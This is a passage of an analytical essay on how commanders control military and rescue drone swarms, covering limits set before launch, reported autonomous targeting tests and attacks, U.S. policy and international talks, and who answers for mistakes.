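Better sensors and links encourage commanders to take decisions back from subordinates. The political scientist P. W. Singer wrote in 2009 about "tactical generals", senior officers who use live video to direct small actions themselves. One four-star general told Singer about watching a drone's video for two hours, ordering a strike on a compound and choosing the size of the bomb. Singer worried that such officers neglect the work only they can do, and that their subordinates learn to wait for permission.

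The general may well have made a better decision than a junior officer would have, but a commander responsible for 50 units would have less than ten minutes for each in an eight-hour shift.

Miller offers stronger reasons for centralising than the temptation to watch. Satellites and helmet cameras have narrowed the information gap that justified mission command. Many operations also need different units to act in a strict order. Jack Watling, an analyst at RUSI, describes attacks in Ukraine in which drones survey a sector, then drones and artillery cut it off and wear down the defenders, and tanks move in last. A unit that moved in early would probably be destroyed. Some equipment, such as satellites, is too scarce to share among junior commanders. Near a coast, a single decision could sink a billion-dollar warship.

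The argument about strict order also applies to drones, but keeping that order does not always require central control during the flight. If four drones have to jam a radar before four others fly past it, a limit such as "do not cross this line before 14:05" coordinates them without any messages.

Miller also cites research by the social scientists Aswamenakul, Smaldino and Marghetis, who argue that organisations should centralise when they need quick decisions and decentralise when they need good ones. By contrast, the usual argument for letting drones decide locally is that it is faster. Both can be right, because the speed of a decision depends on how many deciders have to agree. A drone avoiding a mast needs nobody's agreement. If a group needed ten rounds of averaging at 0.6 seconds each, it would take 6 seconds to agree, whereas a report to the station and an order back would take 1.2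 seconds plus the time needed to decide. A planning program at the station would therefore be faster than the group, but an operator who needed 20 seconds to decide would be slower.

Miller wants to keep mission command because an enemy can cut or falsify communications, and units may have to transmit less to avoid detection. One commander can also absorb only so much information, however good the cameras are. Small units fighting in jungle, where trees block the view from above, would still need to decide for themselves. Miller recommends that soldiers train in both styles and in switching between them. The article draws on scenarios and other scholars' work and does not test the two styles against each other, but its conclusion fits the NATO simulations, in which no single arrangement suited every circumstance.

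### Limits set before launch

When a commander cannot correct the drones in flight, they have to exercise most of their control beforehand, by setting limits on what the drones may do. UNIDIR points out that limits on space and time indirectly affect a swarm's behaviour, even though they may not specify it. If the commander halves the search area, for example, the drones fly closer together and have to avoid one another more often.

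| Limit | Example in the coast search | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Stay west of the lighthouse | False GPS signals shift the boundary |
| Time | Stop searching at 18:00 | The situation changes before then |
| Type of target | Drop rafts only beside people | The software mistakes a seal for a swimmer |
| Number | Drop no more than two rafts | Drones out of contact can't keep a shared count |

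Limits on number are hard for a group to enforce. Suppose each drone carries one raft, and the commander wants no more than two dropped. If each drone counts only its own drops, the group could drop all eight. If the drones share a count, drones 3 and 5 might both receive the message that one drop remains and drop their rafts at the same moment. Loading rafts onto only two of the drones would enforce the limit without any messages, but those two might be far from the people who need the rafts.

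The other limits work mainly by reducing the number of chances to make a mistake. Suppose an armed drone is looking for missile launchers, and its software mistakes one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a launcher. If it passes over 500 lorries, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is

1 − 0.999^500 = 39%

Restricting the drone to a tenth of the area, with 50 lorries in it, reduces the chance of a mistake to 4.9%. A shorter time limit also helps if new lorries keep entering the area. Limiting the drone to one attack would do less to prevent the first mistake but would prevent a second.

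These figures depend on what the area contains. If the software regularly mistakes fuel tankers for launchers, a small area with a fuel depot could be more dangerous than a large area without one. The commander therefore needs to know what is in the permitted area as well as how often the software makes mistakes.

### A Swedish test and a Russian attack

In January 2026, a small drone running Scaleout's software chose and struck its own target at a test range in Sweden. It relied on a map that people had drawn, according to *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026). *Без втручання людей* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of Amir's article, says the drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the parameters and pressed the start button, and a pilot stood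 by but did not intervene.

Scaleout says its software gives every detected object a score, using a weighted formula with criteria that can be set for each mission. The drone then pursues the object with the highest score. Scaleout does not give the formula, but an invented one shows how the choice is divided:

score = w × value of the type + (1 − w) × confidence

Suppose drone 5 detects a possible hull, worth 1.0, with 50% confidence, and a probable lifejacket, worth 0.4, with 90% confidence. If w is 0.5, the hull scores 0.75 and the lifejacket 0.65. If w is 0.3, the hull scores 0.65 and the lifejacket 0.75. Drone 5 picks the object during the flight, but a person who sets w below 0.4 has already decided that the drone will go to the lifejacket first in cases like this one.

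The ranking also changes during the flight. Scaleout says the drone can react without an operator to a higher-priority target that comes into view, so a commander who launches it with one known vehicle in mind may find that it attacked another. Software updates can also change what a limit means. Scaleout offers a system in which units train a shared detection model on their own data and receive the combined version. After an update, "radar vehicle" might cover objects that it did not cover when the commander approved the limit.

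The test is better evidence that the software can choose a target than that a drone can safely do so alone. InternetUA says the link stayed up throughout, although Scaleout says its software did not need one. Test organisers also control which objects are present that the software could mistake for a target. The published accounts differ on details and may describe different flights. Scaleout names the aircraft as an Airolit S1, while InternetUA names BAE Systems' ALMA. Scaleout lists the target types as missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. BAE's press release about the event did not mention a hit.

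An earlier weapon could also choose its own target. InternetUA notes that Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters by itself. A radar signal is usually much easier to tell apart from civilian objects than a vehicle's shape is.

A Russian attack on 6 July 2026 shows how limits can work or fail in war. A small winged drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall and killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites the *New York Times*. Ukrainian investigators say the wreckage proves that Russia lets AI choose the final target. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that they found unencrypted, still readable object-recognition software. Staples (2026), in *The AI drone that killed on its own*, a campaign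 group's newsletter, adds that they found no antenna and that the software had been trained to identify propane tanks.

If the investigators are right, people chose the petrol station and the type of target, and the drone chose the particular tanks. Without an antenna, nobody could have called it back, so the limits set before launch were the only control left. The drone missed. A limit on the type of target does not restrict where a failed attack lands, so a commander has to consider what surrounds every object the drone is allowed to attack. No limit would have helped much here if the people who launched the drone were willing to hit a petrol station with civilians nearby.

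Auterion left more of the choice to a person in a live-fire test in the United States. One operator assigned objectives and authorised effects for three drones but did not have to pilot them. The drones then flew to three separate targets and struck them, according to the company's account in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. A commander can therefore save much labour without letting the drones decide what to attack.

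### The Pentagon's software for mixed fleets

The Pentagon wants software that lets one operator command many kinds of vehicle with something like a mission order. In January 2026, its office for commercial technology, the Defense Innovation Unit, announced a prize of up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator" in *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). The software should translate a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for machines. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who heads the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, wants people to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language instead of clicking through menus.

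The department announced on 19 November 2026 that it had advanced the programme, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). It will publish results when the challenge ends, so the announcement contains little information about how well the software works.

Translating an order requires further decisions. Suppose the coast commander says, "Search the southern bays first, and keep well clear of the helicopter." The software has to decide how far "well clear" is. At 20 metres a second, a drone would cover 100 metres in 5 seconds and a kilometre in 50, so the distance determines whether anyone has time to correct a mistake. The software also has to decide whether "first" means sending all eight drones south or only most of them.

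Human subordinates often repeat an order in their own words so that the superior can catch a misunderstanding. Software could allow a similar check by displaying the boundary, timing and planned routes before launch. Donovan says the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why", and such a display would help with the "what". It would be less useful for finding something the software had left out. Checking matters more as the fleet grows, because a misplaced boundary would apply to every vehicle the operator commands.

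### American policy and international talks

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It replaced a 2012 version, and the presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to update it. Besides its rule on "appropriate levels of human judgment", the 2023 text requires weapons to complete an attack within a time and area consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get further input from the operator. A drone without a link to its operator can only end the attack.

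The directive also requires those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement, according to a U.S. Department of Defense summary. The weapon must also have performed well under realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association notes that senior officials must also review proposed weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the failure to define "appropriate" a missed opportunity to clear up an ambiguity in the 2012 version.

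The vague wording is defensible because a ship's gun that shoots down missiles over open sea may need less human judgment at the moment of firing than a drone over a town. But the vagueness also makes it hard to show that a particular design breaks the rule. A requirement to record the permitted area, time, target types and number of attacks for each mission would be easier to check and would still let commanders set different limits for the gun and the drone.

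International rules are less developed. In 2019, the parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on principles that require humans to retain responsibility for autonomous weapons, because a machine cannot be held to account. In 2023, they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's 2026 review conference, but they did not settle whether the agreement would be binding. The group works by consensus, so one government can block a stronger text.

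The United States and China reportedly went a little further in November 2026. After talks between Presidents Trump and Xi, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, so it is unclear whether "involved" would cover a person who set a target type before launch and had no further contact with the drone.

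### Three ways to combine the drones' judgements

Keeping a human responsible is harder when several drones produce one action together. In a July 2026 Lieber Institute article on drone swarms, Burak Oktenli described three ways to organise such a group and where a human makes the decision in each.

| Rule | Where the human decision is | Difficulty for an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Each drone attacks only when its own threshold is met | In a recorded confirmation for each drone | Small, because the chain of confirmations is clear |
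| The operation succeeds if enough drones reach their targets | In the design and plan for the whole group | One drone's conduct doesn't show whether the operation was lawful |
| One drone leads and the others follow | In the settings that a person gave the leader | The person may not have understood what the followers would do |

Oktenli links the first rule to small Ukrainian drone teams early in the war, the second to Ukraine's growing use of coordinated drones, and the third to Russian long-range strikes. When a leader decides, it is easy to tell where the decision was made, but an enemy who deceives the leader also misdirects the followers.

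Oktenli is right that designers settle much of this before the drones fly, but the three rules leave the position of the human decision more open than the article suggests. Software can apply a threshold without human confirmation. A group can also succeed collectively while people make every individual decision. Spider's Web, for example, did not depend on any one drone, yet each had its own pilot and an assigned target. Responsibility becomes hard to trace when the machines also choose the targets.

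The designer's choice of rule can still have a large effect. Suppose all eight drones film the same object, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly identifying it as a target. If one identification is enough for an attack, the chance of a mistaken attack is 7.7%. If the rule requires two, the chance falls to about 0.3%, so the engineer who chooses between these rules changes the risk almost thirtyfold. Requiring two would miss few real targets, since if each drone recognised a real target 60% of the time, at least two would do so in 99% of cases. However, drones with the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller.

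### Who answers for a mistake

Oktenli argues that responsibility under the law of war depends on a human decision with foreseeable results, and that autonomous weapons tend to spread this decision out. The article draws on a 2022 study by Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, which gives four reasons why people are hard to hold accountable: the law is unsettled, some software is unpredictable, many people contribute to the result, and a commander may be unable to foresee what the weapon will do.

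One answer is that responsibility lies with whoever ordered the launch. Oktenli accepts that a commander who uses a swarm has the same legal duties as one who orders an artillery strike, including the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets. An artillery officer can't predict where each fragment of a shell will land, but has to know roughly how far they spread. By the same reasoning, a swarm's commander has to know its limits and error rates, but doesn't have to explain every choice by every drone. If nobody can supply that information, it is a mistake to launch the swarm.

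This reply is convincing about who has to answer for the mission but less so about who deserves the blame, because a commander can rely in good faith on information that turns out to be wrong. Suppose the developers say their software mistakes one lorry in 1,000 for a launcher, but they never tested it in fog, where the true figure is one in 20. With 50 lorries in the area in fog, the commander expects a 5% chance of a mistaken attack, when the real chance is 92%. The commander still answers for the launch, and the state remains responsible for any unlawful act, but much of the fault lies with the people who tested or approved the software. Convicting an individual of a war crime is harder still, because courts generally require some form of intent or knowledge.

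Emergent behaviour raises a similar difficulty, since no single engineer wrote the pattern that caused the harm. But if the developers tested the drones only one at a time, whoever decided that this was enough shares the blame.

Good records make it easier to divide the fault fairly. Oktenli wants tamper-evident logs of when the sensors agreed, what probability the software assigned to a target, and whether its assessment kept changing. Oktenli also warns that a log can be consistent yet rest on false information, for example if an enemy has slowly distorted what the sensors receive. Investigators therefore need evidence about the inputs as well. Before a new weapon flies, its legal review should, according to Oktenli, establish where human judgement enters in each mode of operation.

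For the coast search, the record could name the person who set the rule for dropping rafts, the engineer who approved the software for use in that weather, and the commander who launched the drones. If drone 5 injured a swimmer with a raft, an investigator could examine each decision separately. The commander would still answer for the whole search, and for launching it if either of the other two names was missing.
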